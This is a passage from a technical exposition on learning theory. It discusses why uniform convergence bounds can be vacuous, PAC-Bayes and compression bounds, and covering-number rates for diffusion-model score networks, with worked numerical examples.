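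Take any collection of samples with total probability at least 1 − η, where η is below 1/4. S and S′ each fall outside it with probability at most η. So there is a sample S for which both S and S′ are in the collection, the trained classifier has a tiny test error ρ, and it misclassifies all of S′. Its error on S′ is 1 and its expected error is at most ρ, so the gap is at least 1 − ρ. Nagarajan and Kolter prove this whenever D exceeds a constant times n by a logarithmic factor.

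An independently drawn sample would practically never resemble S′. But the bad sample is different for each classifier, and a uniform bound can exclude only one set of samples for the whole class. Excluding S′ for every S would exclude almost every possible sample.

A standard norm-based bound fails in the same way. The norm of the weight vector grows like √n here, which cancels the 1/√n in the bound, so the bound does not improve as n grows. Setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with few parameters and a good bound, but that bound does not apply to the classifier that training produced.

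The second construction uses a ReLU network and has no separate noise coordinates. The inputs lie on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to classify points by sphere, using between 4,096 and 65,536 training points. The test error fell roughly like n^(−0.5). To get the bad sample, they moved each training point along its radius to the other sphere and switched its label, which again leaves the distribution unchanged. The trained network misclassified all of these points, even when there were more than 60,000. They observed this crucial step in trained ReLU networks but did not prove it. They do have a complete proof for an infinitely wide network with exponential activations, in which only the output weights are trained.

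Pictures of the learned boundary between the classes suggest why this happens. Near each training point, the boundary bends away from that point and past its counterpart on the other sphere. Near random test points, it mostly lies between the spheres. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many small irregularities near the training data.

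### How far the result reaches

In these constructions, every two-sided uniform bound is nearly vacuous, even for the smallest possible class, but the result doesn't cover all neural networks. The sphere example also depends on its settings. With radii 1 and 2, the network classified both the test points and the modified training points perfectly, so the lower bound no longer held. When there are too many training points for the network's size, it doesn't misclassify all of the modified points.

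Nagarajan and Kolter add that uniform bounds may still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay, and the thesis repeats this. This is more plausible because the small AlexNet trained with weight decay could not fit random labels, although that failure doesn't by itself make a bound small.

Some later descriptions of the theorem claim more than it proves. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) takes it as a strong argument that no method based on uniform convergence is likely to explain generalisation. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) says it proves that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning, because such a set contains networks that memorise noise. That reason comes from the random-label experiments. The 2019 constructions are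 for particular data distributions and training procedures, and they exclude networks that memorise noise, since every function in the class has a small test error.

The proof also needs the bound to be two-sided. On S′ the empirical error is far above the expected error, but a guarantee for a trained network only has to rule out an expected error far above the empirical error. The one-sided gap R(f) − R_n(f) never exceeds ρ in these constructions, because R(f) is at most ρ for every function in the class. But using this fact requires already knowing that all the functions have small expected error, which the bound was supposed to show.

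Covering arguments don't use the distinction. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities limit deviations equally in both directions. The one-sided inequality from the last section gives an excess risk of at most 17u, and the same net and proof also limit how far a sample average can exceed the expectation. For a function with expected excess loss near zero and average excess loss 1 on S′, this requires 1 ≤ 4 · sqrt(u · u), so u is at least about 1/4. The bound on excess risk is then more than 4. Localising the variance therefore doesn't help in these examples, although it helped a lot for regression.

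The constructions all concern classification. A score network has a different loss and a target that averages over noise, so showing that uniform bounds fail for it in the same way would require a separate argument.

### Weighing functions unequally

A union bound charges every function in the net the same price, log N(ε). *PAC-Bayes* bounds let the price vary. Before seeing the data, one chooses a probability distribution P over functions, called the prior. After training, one chooses a second distribution Q, from which the network is drawn afresh for each prediction. Leroux and colleagues give a version due to Catoni. For a loss between 0 and 1 and any λ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − η,

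expected loss ≤ empirical loss + (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/η))/λ + λ/(8n),

where both losses are averages over Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P. With the best λ, the last two terms add up to

sqrt((KL(Q‖P) + log(1/η))/(2n)).

If P is spread evenly over a net and Q always picks the same member, KL(Q‖P) is log N(ε), and the result is the familiar union bound. A better prior can make the divergence much smaller. If P adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to the initial weights and Q adds the same noise to the trained weights, KL(Q‖P) is the squared distance between the two sets of weights, divided by 2s². If training moves the weights a distance of 10 and the network still works with s = 0.1, the divergence is 5,000. For 50,000 data points, the square-root term in the bound is then about 0.22, regardless of the number of weights.

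*Compression* bounds use a prior that favours short descriptions. If a network can be written in k bits using a code fixed in advance, its complexity term is k log 2. For the full-size AlexNet and its 1.2 million training images, the square root in the bound is below 0.5 only if the network's 60 million weights compress to about 870,000 bits, or about one bit for every 70 weights.

By 2019, some bounds of this kind were below 1 for real image data. Nagarajan and Kolter list one by Dziugaite and Roy (2017) for MNIST and one by Zhou and colleagues (2019) for ImageNet. The first is for a network with random weights whose distribution was optimised to make the bound small. The second is for a network that was also compressed. A bound below 1 is a modest achievement on ImageNet, because guessing at random among its 1,000 categories gives an error of 0.999.

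Such a bound applies directly to the compressed or random network, but it doesn't explain why the original network works, and it is hard to transfer back to the original. One common method of transferring it adds the changes in expected and empirical loss caused by the random weights. The thesis proves that the two-sided bound limits how small the result can be. In the constructions above, the result can't fall below about 0.22, although the true gap is nearly zero. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that compression and added noise may succeed because they erase the small irregularities near the training data.

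For language models, the bound depends crucially on what counts as a data point. Suppose a model has a billion weights and is trained on 10 million independent documents of 1,000 words each. For a loss between 0 and 1, getting the square root below 0.5 requires compressing the model to about 7 million bits, less than a hundredth of a bit per weight. If all 10 billion words were independent, the limit would be about 7 bits per weight, which ordinary rounding could nearly achieve. But words in the same document depend on one another, so the inequality above permits only the first calculation. A proof that treated individual words as data points would have to account for this dependence.

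### Covering only what training visits

Leroux and colleagues review a more recent approach, which replaces the fixed class by the set of weights that one training run passes through. They define the gap in one direction only, as the largest value of R(f) − R_n(f) over this set. Most of the bounds they review have the form

sqrt((complexity of the set + dependence on the sample + log(1/η))/n),

apart from constants. The complexity can be the logarithm of a covering number, now for a much smaller set.

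The complexity term can be small. A run of 100,000 steps visits at most 100,000 functions, and the logarithm of 100,000 is 11.5. If the run did not depend on the sample, the union bound for 50,000 data points would be about 0.01. But the run does depend on the sample, so nobody can fix its net before the data arrive. The set that contains only the final network has a covering number of 1 whether the network has learned something or memorised random labels, so the whole difference between these cases has to appear in the dependence term.

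That term is an information measure. In one version, it is the logarithm of the largest factor by which an event can be more likely when a training run is paired with its own sample than when it is paired with an unrelated one. It is infinite if the data are continuous and the sample can be reconstructed from a run without any randomness. Leroux and colleagues call these terms intractable for the optimisers used in practice.

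Several papers in the survey refine the complexity term instead. Some use a fractal dimension, which describes how quickly the covering number grows as ε shrinks. But any finite set of points has dimension zero, so the dimension is the same for every actual run, which has finitely many steps. Other bounds use the shortest tree connecting all the visited points and sum powers of its edge lengths. This sum is larger when the points are spread out than when they are close together.

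A 2026 paper by Tuci and colleagues removes the information term by assuming *stability*. Roughly, if someone replaces J data points, each function visited in the original training run must have a counterpart in the new run whose loss differs by at most β_n J on average. The bound is useful only if β_n is small enough, and the remaining difficulty is proving this for the training procedures of large networks.

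### Bounds without a class

Stability can also give a bound without a cover. If replacing one data point barely changes the trained function, its low training loss can't come from fitting individual points. This argument pairs each function only with its own training sample and similar ones, so the reversed sample S′ isn't a problem. But the usual definition, uniform stability, requires the condition to hold for every possible dataset. Zhang and colleagues point out that it therefore can't distinguish true labels from random ones.

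Chatterjee and Zielinski look for stability that depends on the data. In their account, gradient descent generalises when the gradients of different training examples point in similar directions. They illustrate this with a six-weight linear model, four training examples and one test example. In the "real" dataset, each example has one feature of its own and a sixth feature shared by all. Every training example pushes the shared feature's weight in the same direction, so that weight grows four times as fast as the weights on the four training examples' own features. Training from zero ends with 0.8 on the shared feature and 0.2 on each of those four. The prediction for the test example is 0.8 in size, where the correct value is 1. The "random" dataset has no shared feature. Gradient descent again fits all four training examples exactly, but it predicts 0 for the test example.

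The class and the algorithm are the same for both datasets, and the model can fit both. The datasets differ in how much their examples have in common, which no covering number of the class captures. Chatterjee and Zielinski also report that their measure of agreement between gradients differs greatly between real and random data for several image networks.

A much simpler way to measure a classifier's expected error is to test it on images not used in training. By Hoeffding's inequality for a single function, 10,000 such images are enough for an accurate estimate. The error is therefore known even when a vacuous bound fails to explain it. A score network is harder to check because its denoising loss on new data includes the unknown constant C_t. Held-out data therefore show which of two networks is closer to the true score, but not how close either one is.

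## Covering score networks when the score is unbounded, 2023

The covering bounds in the earlier sections assumed a bounded loss and inputs from a bounded domain. Neither assumption holds here, because scores can grow without limit as the noise vanishes and noised points can lie anywhere in space. The loss on a single data point is also an integral over noise levels and over the noise, so a net for the networks does not directly give a net for their losses. Oko and colleagues showed that large scores and distant points are very rare, then truncated both.

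The 2023 analysis assumes that the data density p_0 is supported on the cube [−1,1]^d, stays between two positive constants there, and has Besov smoothness β. Besov smoothness is measured on average over the cube rather than at the worst point, so p_0 may have jumps if β is small.

### How large the score gets

The score is an average of −z/σ_t, and each coordinate of the noise z is typically of size 1, so the score is usually at most of order 1/σ_t, which is about 1/√(2t) for small t.

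Points outside the range of the data have larger scores. After shrinking, the clean data points lie in the cube [−m_t, m_t]^d. If some coordinate of x lies a distance rσ_t outside this cube, the noise in that coordinate was at least r standard deviations. Oko and colleagues prove that the score at x is at most of order max(r,1)/σ_t and the density p_t(x) at most of order exp(−r²/2). Apart from logarithms, the probability that r exceeds c · sqrt(log n) is therefore at most about n^(−c²/2). For a suitable c, the score almost never exceeds a constant times sqrt(log n)/σ_t.

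### A network built from blurred splines

A covering bound is useful only if the class contains a network close to the true score. The score is a function of d + 1 variables, the coordinates of x and the time t, but p_0 determines it at every noise level, and p_0 has only d variables. The construction in the 2023 paper uses this fact to avoid the slower rate for arbitrary functions of d + 1 variables.

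The construction starts from *B-splines*. A B-spline of order l is the convolution of l + 1 copies of the function that is 1 on [0,1] and 0 elsewhere. It is a box for l = 0, a tent for l = 1, and a smoother bump for higher orders. In d dimensions, the construction multiplies d of these bumps, one per coordinate, then shifts and rescales the products to fill the cube. A weighted sum of K of these products matches p_0 with a root-mean-square error of order K^(−β/d), by a known result that Suzuki had used for regression in 2018.

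Adding noise acts linearly on densities. To get p_t from p_0, one shrinks the density by the factor m_t and convolves it with a Gaussian of variance σ_t². If p_0 is nearly a weighted sum of splines, then p_t is nearly the same weighted sum of *diffused* splines, which have gone through the same shrinking and blurring. The weights in the sum don't depend on t, so K numbers describe the density at all noise levels. Since the noise is independent across coordinates, a diffused spline is still a product of functions of one variable. For the box, that function is

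(1/m_t) · [Φ(x/σ_t) − Φ((x − m_t)/σ_t)],

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At small t this is a box with slightly rounded corners, and at large t it is a broad bump.

A small network can compute a diffused spline to within any ε. The proof first cuts off the Gaussian integral at a distance of order sqrt(log(1/ε)) standard deviations. It then replaces the exponential with a Taylor polynomial of about log(1/ε) terms. This leaves the integral of a polynomial over an interval, which has an explicit formula in x, m_t and 1/σ_t. Separate parts of the network compute m_t and σ_t from t, take reciprocals, and multiply the results. The whole network has depth of order log⁴(1/ε) and about log⁸(1/ε) non-zero weights.

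Oko and colleagues require this accuracy in the supremum norm, over a bounded region of x and at all noise levels in use, because the full network magnifies the blocks' errors. It adds up about K blocks, with coefficients that can be as large as a power of K, and then divides by a density that can be as small as a power of 1/K. If the blocks were accurate only on average, their errors could be concentrated where the division magnifies them most.

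For example, let d = 2, β = 2 and K = 1,000, and ignore constants. The splines match p_0 only to within 0.001, but in the proof the network's sums match the sums of diffused splines to within about 3 × 10^(−32). This precision doesn't make the network too large, because the size of a block grows only like a power of log(1/ε).

### Dividing by a small density

The score is the quotient ∇p_t/p_t. The network approximates p_t and σ_t∇p_t by two separate sums, replaces the first sum by K^(−(2β+1)/d) wherever it is smaller, and then divides the second sum by the first. It also clips the result so the final output is at most of order sqrt(log K)/σ_t.

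Inside the shrunken cube [−m_t, m_t]^d, the density p_t stays above a positive constant, so the division magnifies the errors in the two sums by a factor of only about sqrt(log K)/σ_t. Just outside the cube, p_t falls toward zero, and the division can magnify errors by a further factor of K^((2β+1)/d), which is about 30 million in the example.

To offset this factor, Oko and colleagues assume that p_0 is infinitely smooth in a thin strip along the edge of its support, slightly wider than K^(−1/d). The splines can then match p_0 in the strip with a root-mean-square error of order K^(−(3β+2)/d), or 10^(−12) in the example. After magnification, the mean-square error from this region is of order 10^(−9), well below the overall target of 10^(−6). The assumption is artificial, but the strip gets thinner as K grows, and they note that the assumption would be unnecessary for a density that decays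 slowly enough.

Farther out, where p_t is below K^(−(2β+1)/d), the network may approximate the score poorly. The score is unbounded and the networks are clipped, so every network in the class has infinite supremum-norm error over all of space. The mean-square error, however, weights the squared error at each point by p_t. In the low-density region, up to a certain distance from the cube, the squared error is at most of order log K/σ_t², so its weighted contribution is at most of order K^(−(2β+1)/d)/σ_t² up to logarithms, which is smaller than the error from the splines. Beyond that distance, the Gaussian tail makes the contribution negligible.

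The approximation theorem therefore gives a guarantee in mean square. There is a network s such that, for every t between t_0 and T,

E‖s(x_t,t) − ∇ log p_t(x_t)‖² ≤ C · K^(−2β/d) · log K/σ_t².

The network has depth of order log⁴K, width of order K log⁶K and about K log⁸K non-zero weights. Its weights can be as large as exp(C log⁴K). The starting time t_0 is a power of 1/K, and T is of order log K.

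The splines that approximate p_0 are needed only at early times. K splines are spaced about K^(−1/d) apart, and the noise blurs the density over a distance of about σ_t. Once t is a little above K^(−2/d), the blur is wider than the spacing. The kth derivatives of p_t are then at most of order σ_t^(−k), however rough p_0 was. Oko and colleagues take the density at such a time t_* as a new starting point and approximate it with high-order splines. With spacing h, the error is of order (h/σ_{t_*})^k, which a large enough k makes as small as needed. From 2t_* onward, this improves the bound to K^(−2(β+1)/d)/σ_t² and makes the assumption about the edge unnecessary. The final network blends the early and late approximations over a short interval where both are valid.

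### Accuracy at every point of a likely region

The later paper *Regularity of the score function in generative models* (Stéphanovitch, 2025) reaches a similar result by a shorter argument. It proves that, for any η below 1/4 and any t, the score itself is smooth on a convex region that contains the noised point x_t with probability at least 1 − η. On this region, the score and its derivatives up to order β have size at most of order t^(−1/2) times a power of log(1/η).

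Standard theorems then give a network with about K weights whose error is at most of order K^(−β/d)/√t at every point of the region, up to logarithmic factors. Squaring this bound gives K^(−2β/d)/t, which matches the 2023 bound at early times, since σ_t² is about 2t. This approach needs no splines, division or special treatment of the edge. The region also changes only once as t increases, which makes it easier to build a single network for a range of noise levels.

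The region can't be all of space. Stéphanovitch proves that if the data lie in a bounded set, the largest slope of the score over all x is at least of order 1/t. On the likely region, the slope stays bounded as t goes to zero if β is at least 2. The score also grows like 1/t at a fixed point away from the data, while its typical size is at most 1/√t.

The two theorems make different assumptions about the data. Stéphanovitch writes the density as exp(−u + a), where u is strongly convex and a has smoothness β. This allows densities on the whole space, including some mixtures of Gaussians, and densities that fall to zero at the edge of a convex set. Oko and colleagues assume that the density stays above a positive constant up to the edge of a cube.

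High-probability bounds also help when the data lie on a low-dimensional curved surface inside a much higher-dimensional space. *Convergence of Diffusion Models Under the Manifold Hypothesis in High-Dimensions* (Azangulov, Rousseau and Deligiannidis, 2024) studies how precisely the score points from a noised point toward its clean original. It uses results on the maximum of Gaussian processes to show that, with high probability, this precision depends on the dimension of the surface and not on that of the surrounding space. A worst-case bound over all noise vectors would not show this, because the worst vectors point in directions that random noise almost never takes.

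### Stopping early and clipping the network

The existence of a good network says nothing about whether training finds it. For that, the proof needs a ceiling on the loss and a net for the class. Written out, the denoising loss on one clean point x is

ℓ(s,x) = ∫ E‖s(m_t x + σ_t z, t) + z/σ_t‖² dt, for t from t_0 to T,

where the expectation runs over the noise z.

The squared length of the training target −z/σ_t has mean d/σ_t², which is about d/(2t) for small t. The integral of this mean from t_0 grows like (d/2) log(1/t_0), so with t_0 = 0 the loss would be infinite for every network. For one-dimensional standard Gaussian data, even the true score would have infinite loss, because its loss at time t is C_t = 1/σ_t² − 1, whose integral also diverges.

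*Early stopping* avoids this by training only from a small positive t_0 and ending the reverse process there. (In machine learning, the term more often means ending the training early.) Azangulov and colleagues describe it as common practice, since the score causes numerical problems at t = 0. The generated samples keep a little noise, which at t_0 = 0.0001 has a standard deviation of 0.014 in each coordinate, for data between −1 and 1. Oko and colleagues let t_0 be a power of 1/n, so the integral of 1/σ_t² is of order log n. Squaring t_0, for example from 0.0001 to 0.00000001, only doubles log(1/t_0).

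The network's output also needs a limit. With the depth and weights in the approximation theorem, the rounding argument allows outputs as large as exp(log⁸K), ignoring constants. For K = 1,000, that number has more than two million digits. Oko and colleagues therefore keep only the networks whose output at time t is at most a constant times sqrt(log n)/σ_t. This restriction doesn't hurt the approximation, because the network built from splines already satisfies it.

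The ceiling on the loss follows from ‖a + b‖² ≤ 2‖a‖² + 2‖b‖². For every network in the restricted class and every clean point,

ℓ(s,x) ≤ C · ∫ (log n + d)/σ_t² dt ≤ C′ · log² n,

where C′ may depend on d. The clipping level contributes one factor of log n, and the integral over time contributes the other. For d = 1, n = 10,000, t_0 = 1/n and T = log n, the integral of 1/σ_t² is 13.5. If the networks are clipped at 2 · sqrt(log n)/σ_t, the ceiling is about 1,000. That is far above a classifier's maximum loss of 1, but the ceiling now grows very slowly with n.

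### From a net of networks to a net of losses

The union bound applies to average losses, so it requires a finite set of losses such that every ℓ(s,·) lies within ε of one of them for all x in [−1,1]^d. The rounding argument gives a net of networks, but only on a bounded set of inputs. Lemma C.2 of the 2023 paper relates this net to the required set of losses.

The proof first restricts space to a cube whose side is a constant times sqrt(log n). Given a clean point in [−1,1]^d, the noised point x_t is Gaussian, with a mean in [−1,1]^d and a standard deviation of at most 1 in each coordinate. The probability that x_t leaves the larger cube is at most a power of 1/n, and increasing the constant makes the exponent as large as desired. Outside the cube, the squared output of a clipped network is at most of order log n/t_0, which is a power of n. The Gaussian tail also makes the target's contribution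 there tiny. Ignoring the region outside a large enough cube therefore changes every loss by at most 2ε/3, provided ε is no smaller than some power of 1/n.

Inside the cube, the proof uses the inequality from the first section, which bounds the difference between the squared losses of two networks s and s′ with target u by ‖s − s′‖(‖s‖ + ‖s′‖ + 2‖u‖). Clipping bounds ‖s‖ and ‖s′‖. The target u equals −(x_t − m_t x)/σ_t², so its length inside the cube is at most of order sqrt(log n)/t_0. The sum ‖s‖ + ‖s′‖ + 2‖u‖ is therefore at most a power of n, and integrating it over a time range of order log n still gives at most a power of n, say n^a. If the outputs of two networks differ by at most ε/(3n^a) in the cube, their truncated losses differ by at most ε/3.

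The representatives are the truncated losses of the networks in a net of radius ε/(3n^a). Any loss in the class is within 2ε/3 of its truncated version, which is within ε/3 of a representative. The representatives therefore form an ε-net for the losses, with no more members than the net of networks.

The finer net costs little, because the radius enters the rounding count, SL log(LWB/ε) for B at least 1, only through the logarithm. Replacing ε by ε/(3n^a) adds a · SL · log n, plus a small constant multiple of SL. The larger domain also changes only the quantity inside the logarithm. The entropy of the losses is therefore at most of order

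S · L · log(L · W · B · n/ε).

Substituting the network from the approximation theorem gives

log N(ε) ≤ C · K · (log¹⁶K + log¹²K · log(1/ε)).

The product SL contributes K log¹²K, and the logarithm of the largest weight contributes a factor of log⁴K, so the leading term is of order K log¹⁶K. If K is a power of n, as in the application to rates, the finer net adds only a term of order K log¹³K. For K = 1,000, the leading term is about 330 times larger, ignoring constants. Most of the entropy comes from the network's size and huge weights, and very little from the unbounded domain or the integral in the loss.

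The powers of the logarithm are very large at realistic sizes, since log¹⁶K is about 27 trillion when K = 1,000. The class that Stéphanovitch uses at early times has an entropy of at most order K log²(1/ε) for small ε. The factor log²(1/ε) is about 85 at ε = 0.0001, although the theorem leaves the constants and some powers of logarithms in the approximation error unspecified.

### A Gaussian example

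For one-dimensional Gaussian data with mean 0 and variance v, every quantity in the argument has a formula. Such data are unbounded, so they fall outside the 2023 theorem, but they show the sizes involved. The noised point x_t is Gaussian with variance m_t²v + σ_t², and the score is

−x/(m_t²v + σ_t²).

For n = 10,000 and t = 0.001, σ_t is 0.0447, the typical size of the target −z/σ_t is 22, and a clipping level of 2 · sqrt(log n)/σ_t is 136.

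| Standard deviation of the data | Score | Typical size of the score | Size of x at which the score reaches 136 | Probability of a larger x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −x | 1 | 136 | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | −83x | 9 | 1.6 | less than 10^(−49) |
| 0.01 | −477x | 22 | 0.28 | 5 × 10^(−10) |

The score is steep only if the data are concentrated on a scale comparable to the noise or smaller. For widely spread data, clipping never affects the true score, but it is still needed to limit the other networks in the class.

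Cutting space at 2 · sqrt(log n) keeps the interval from −6.07 to 6.07. For standard Gaussian data, x_t falls outside this interval with probability 1.3 × 10^(−9). A clipped network's squared output there is at most about 18,400. Including the target, the discarded part of the average loss at this noise level is at most 0.00005, which is below 1/n. Extending the cutoff to 3 · sqrt(log n), or 9.1, reduces the discarded part to about 3 × 10^(−15).

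Inside the shorter interval, the target for a clean point at 1 can be as large as 3,540. Two clipped networks that differ by γ can have squared losses that differ by about 7,350γ. Covering the losses at radius 0.0001 therefore requires a net over the networks that is 7,350 times finer. For a class of networks with 330 weights, like the earlier example, this raises the entropy from 5,800 to about 8,700. Using the target's average size instead of its maximum would reduce the factor of 7,350 to about 310, but the entropy would still be about 7,700.

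## From the cover to rates for scores and samples, 2023

With a ceiling on the loss and a net of losses, the proof for score networks can follow the pattern of the regression bounds. Let C be the largest loss that any network in the class can have on a clean data point, and let N(ε) be the number of losses in the net. Oko and colleagues state that if N(ε) is at least 3, the expected mean-square score error of the trained network is at most

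2 × (approximation error) + (2C/n) · ((37/9) log N(ε) + 32) + 3ε.

Yakovlev and Puchkin pointed out in 2025 that one step of the proof is invalid. All the rates that Oko and colleagues derive from the theorem depend on that step.

The approximation error has a factor of 2 here instead of the 4 in Hayakawa and Suzuki's inequality for regression. The denoising loss already averages over the noise, so their second doubling is unnecessary. The fraction 37/9 is the sum of 4, which comes from the largest fluctuation among the N(ε) representatives, and 1/9, which comes from the lower limit on r_j, by which the proof divides each sum.

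The Gaussian example from the last section had a ceiling of about 1,000 and an entropy of about 8,700 at n = 10,000, which makes the middle term about 7,200. For comparison, a network that outputs zero everywhere has a score error of about 9 on standard Gaussian data, because the squared score averages 1 at every noise level and the time integral has length log n. If the ceiling stayed at 1,000, the middle term would fall below 9 at about eight million data points.

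### The rate and its logarithms

The network built from K splines has an approximation error of order K^(−2β/d) log² n after integration over time. The ceiling is of order log² n and the entropy of order K log¹⁶ n, so the estimation error is of order K log¹⁸ n/n. Apart from the logarithms, this is the same trade-off as in regression, and the best size is again

K = n^(d/(2β+d)).

(One passage of the paper prints the exponent with a minus sign, which would make the network shrink as the data grow. The appendix has the correct sign.) With ε = n^(−2β/(2β+d)), the score error is at most a constant times

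n^(−2β/(2β+d)) · log¹⁸ n.

The power of n is the same as for estimating a function of smoothness β by regression, even though the score involves a derivative of the density and derivatives are usually harder to estimate than the functions themselves. The powers match because the theorem bounds an integral over noise levels. At a single noise level the approximation error is proportional to 1/σ_t², which is large near t_0, but the integral of 1/σ_t² is only of order log n.

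The logarithms greatly affect the bound. Its values for d = 2 and β = 2, with the hidden constant set to 1, are as follows.

| n | n^(−2/3) | log¹⁸ n | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 10^(−4) | 3 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^16 |
| 10^12 | 10^(−8) | 9 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^17 |
| 10^30 | 10^(−20) | 1.3 × 10^33 | 1.3 × 10^13 |
| 10^57 | 10^(−38) | 1.3 × 10^38 | 1.3 |

The product grows until n reaches about 500 billion, and it falls below 1 only near n = 10^57. The theorem describes how fast the error shrinks as the amount of data grows without limit, but it doesn't give the number of images to collect.

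At least some of these logarithms come from the method, not the problem. According to *Generalization bounds for score-based generative models* (Stéphanovitch, Aamari and Levrard, 2025), Dou and colleagues in 2024 obtained optimal rates without a logarithmic factor for the total variation distance of the generated samples. They considered densities on an interval and estimated the score with a kernel method instead of a neural network.

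### Sampling times and noise

So far, the loss on each data point has been an exact average over noise levels and noise vectors. In practice, the training program repeatedly picks a data point, a time t and a noise vector z at random, and compares the network's output with the target −z/σ_t. It minimises the average loss over M such draws. This average approximates the empirical risk, which in turn approximates the expected loss.

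Oko and colleagues bound the additional error by repeating the covering argument with the data held fixed and M in place of n. But the loss on a single draw can be much larger than the average over all times, because the squared target near t_0 is of order 1/t_0. If the program draws times uniformly between t_0 and T, the additional error is of order K/(t_0 M), apart from logarithms. M must be about n/t_0 for this to fall to the estimation error of K/n. With n = 10,000 and t_0 = 1/n, that is 100 million draws, or 10,000 for each data point.

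A different choice of times removes the factor 1/t_0. The program draws t with a probability density proportional to 1/t and multiplies the loss of each draw by

t · log(T/t_0)/(T − t_0).

Small times are now sampled more often but weighted less, which leaves the expected loss unchanged. The weighted squared target is of order t · (1/t), so it no longer grows as t shrinks. About n draws are then enough, or one for each data point. Training normally passes over the data many times with fresh noise, so it easily meets this condition.

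With t_0 = 0.0001 and T = 9.2, only 0.1% of uniformly drawn times are below 0.01. For one-dimensional data, these few draws contribute 17% of the average squared target, so the average is unstable unless M is large. If times are instead drawn with density proportional to 1/t, 40% are below 0.01.

Stéphanovitch and colleagues leave out this layer and assume exact integrals. They also assume exact minimisation, but note that their results still hold if the minimisation error is small enough. None of these theorems shows that stochastic gradient descent gets close to the minimum. *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Diffusion Model Training* sets the same question aside as "perhaps the biggest problem in theoretical machine learning".

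### From score error to total variation

A user of a diffusion model cares about the samples, not the score. One measure of sample quality is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance between the generated distribution and the data distribution is 0.1, their probabilities for any event differ by at most ten percentage points.

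Oko and colleagues split this distance into three parts. The first arises because the reverse process stops at t_0, which leaves a little noise in the samples. Apart from the spline approximation error, it is at most √t_0 times a power of n, so it is negligible if t_0 is a small enough power of 1/n. The second arises because the process starts from pure Gaussian noise instead of the distribution of fully noised data. It shrinks like e^(−T), so a T of order log n is enough.

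The third part comes from using the learned score ŝ instead of the true one, and *Girsanov's theorem* bounds it. The idea is to compare the two reverse processes over a short time dt. Both add Gaussian noise with variance 2dt to each coordinate, but their average moves differ by 2(ŝ − ∇ log p_t) dt. The Kullback–Leibler divergence for this step, again the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance, is

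‖ŝ − ∇ log p_t‖² dt.

Adding up all the steps gives the divergence between the distributions of entire paths. The average is taken over paths of the true process, whose points are distributed like noised data, so the total is exactly the mean-square score error. The network therefore has to be accurate only where noised data fall, even though the sampler follows the network's output.

By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence. A score error of 0.02 therefore adds at most 0.1. Taking the square root of the 2023 bound gives a total variation distance of order

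n^(−β/(2β+d)) · log⁹ n.

This power of the logarithm comes from the derivation in the appendix and differs from the one in the main text's theorem. For d = 2 and β = 2, the rate is n^(−1/3), so halving the distance takes eight times as much data, ignoring the logarithms.

No method can achieve a better power of n for all densities of smoothness β, and the proof of this lower bound also uses metric entropy. If two densities are a distance ε apart and bounded away from zero, one observation provides roughly order ε² of information for telling them apart, and n observations provide order nε². The class of densities has an ε-packing whose size has a logarithm of order ε^(−d/β). An estimator with an error well below ε could identify any member of this packing, but that takes order ε^(−d/β) of information, so it is impossible if nε² is much smaller. Setting the two equal gives ε = n^(−β/(2β+d)).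 Oko and colleagues make the argument precise with a 1999 theorem by Yang and Barron.

Simulating the reverse process in finitely many steps adds another error. With equal steps of length h, their bound on this error is of order h²/t_0³, apart from logarithms. At t_0 = 0.0001, reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 90 million steps. Choosing the step times better avoids this. *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Diffusion Model Training* cites a 2024 theorem by Benton and colleagues in which the number of steps grows only like the dimension times the squared logarithm of the final noise level.

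### A faster rate in Wasserstein distance

The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike total variation, it depends on how far misplaced samples are from where they should be. If 1% of the samples are 0.1 away from their proper places, the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.001, while the total variation distance can be 0.01.

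Oko and colleagues reset any sample far outside the data cube to zero, so no sample has to move very far, and the rate for total variation also holds for the Wasserstein distance. But it isn't the best possible. They cite Niles-Weed and Berthet (2022) for a lower bound of order

n^(−(β+1)/(2β+d)),

and for an estimator, based on wavelets, that achieves this rate in three or more dimensions. For d = 4 and β = 2, the rate is n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/4). Halving the distance then takes about 6 times as much data instead of 16 times.

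To reach the faster rate with a diffusion model, Oko and colleagues use the fact that late steps of the reverse process hardly move a sample. From noise level t onward, a sample moves a distance of only about √t. They divide the time axis into about log n intervals and compare two processes that differ only in whether they use the true or the learned score on one interval. By Girsanov's theorem, the share of paths on which the two disagree is at most of order the square root of the score error on that interval. One can turn one distribution into the other by moving each of these samples back along its path to the start of the interval and then forward along a path of the other process. If the interval has noise levels near t, its contribution to the Wasserstein distance is therefore at most of order

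√t × (score error on the interval)^(1/2),

apart from logarithms.

This alone doesn't improve the rate, because √t is close to 1 at high noise levels. At those levels the score estimate has to be more accurate, which is possible because noise smooths the density. A network with about t^(−d/2) non-zero weights is then large enough, and a smaller network has a smaller estimation error. Oko and colleagues therefore train a separate network on each interval. The next table shows the effect on selected intervals for d = 4, β = 2 and n = 10^8, ignoring constants and logarithms.

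| Noise level t | Non-zero weights | Score error | Contribution to the distance | Contribution with one network for all times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10^(−4) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.04 | 625 | 7 × 10^(−6) | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| 0.16 | 39 | 1.4 × 10^(−6) | 0.0005 | 0.004 |
| 0.64 | 2 | 10^(−6) | 0.0008 | 0.008 |

With a single network, the largest contributions come from high noise levels, where the network is much larger than necessary. Using separate networks keeps every contribution to at most n^(−3/8), which is 0.001 here. The exponent in the theorem is worse than the one in the lower bound by an arbitrarily small amount.

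Most diffusion models use one network for all times. Oko and colleagues suggest that training might still find a simpler function at high noise levels on its own, and they note that practitioners sometimes give these levels more weight. Both points are plausible, but neither is part of the proof.

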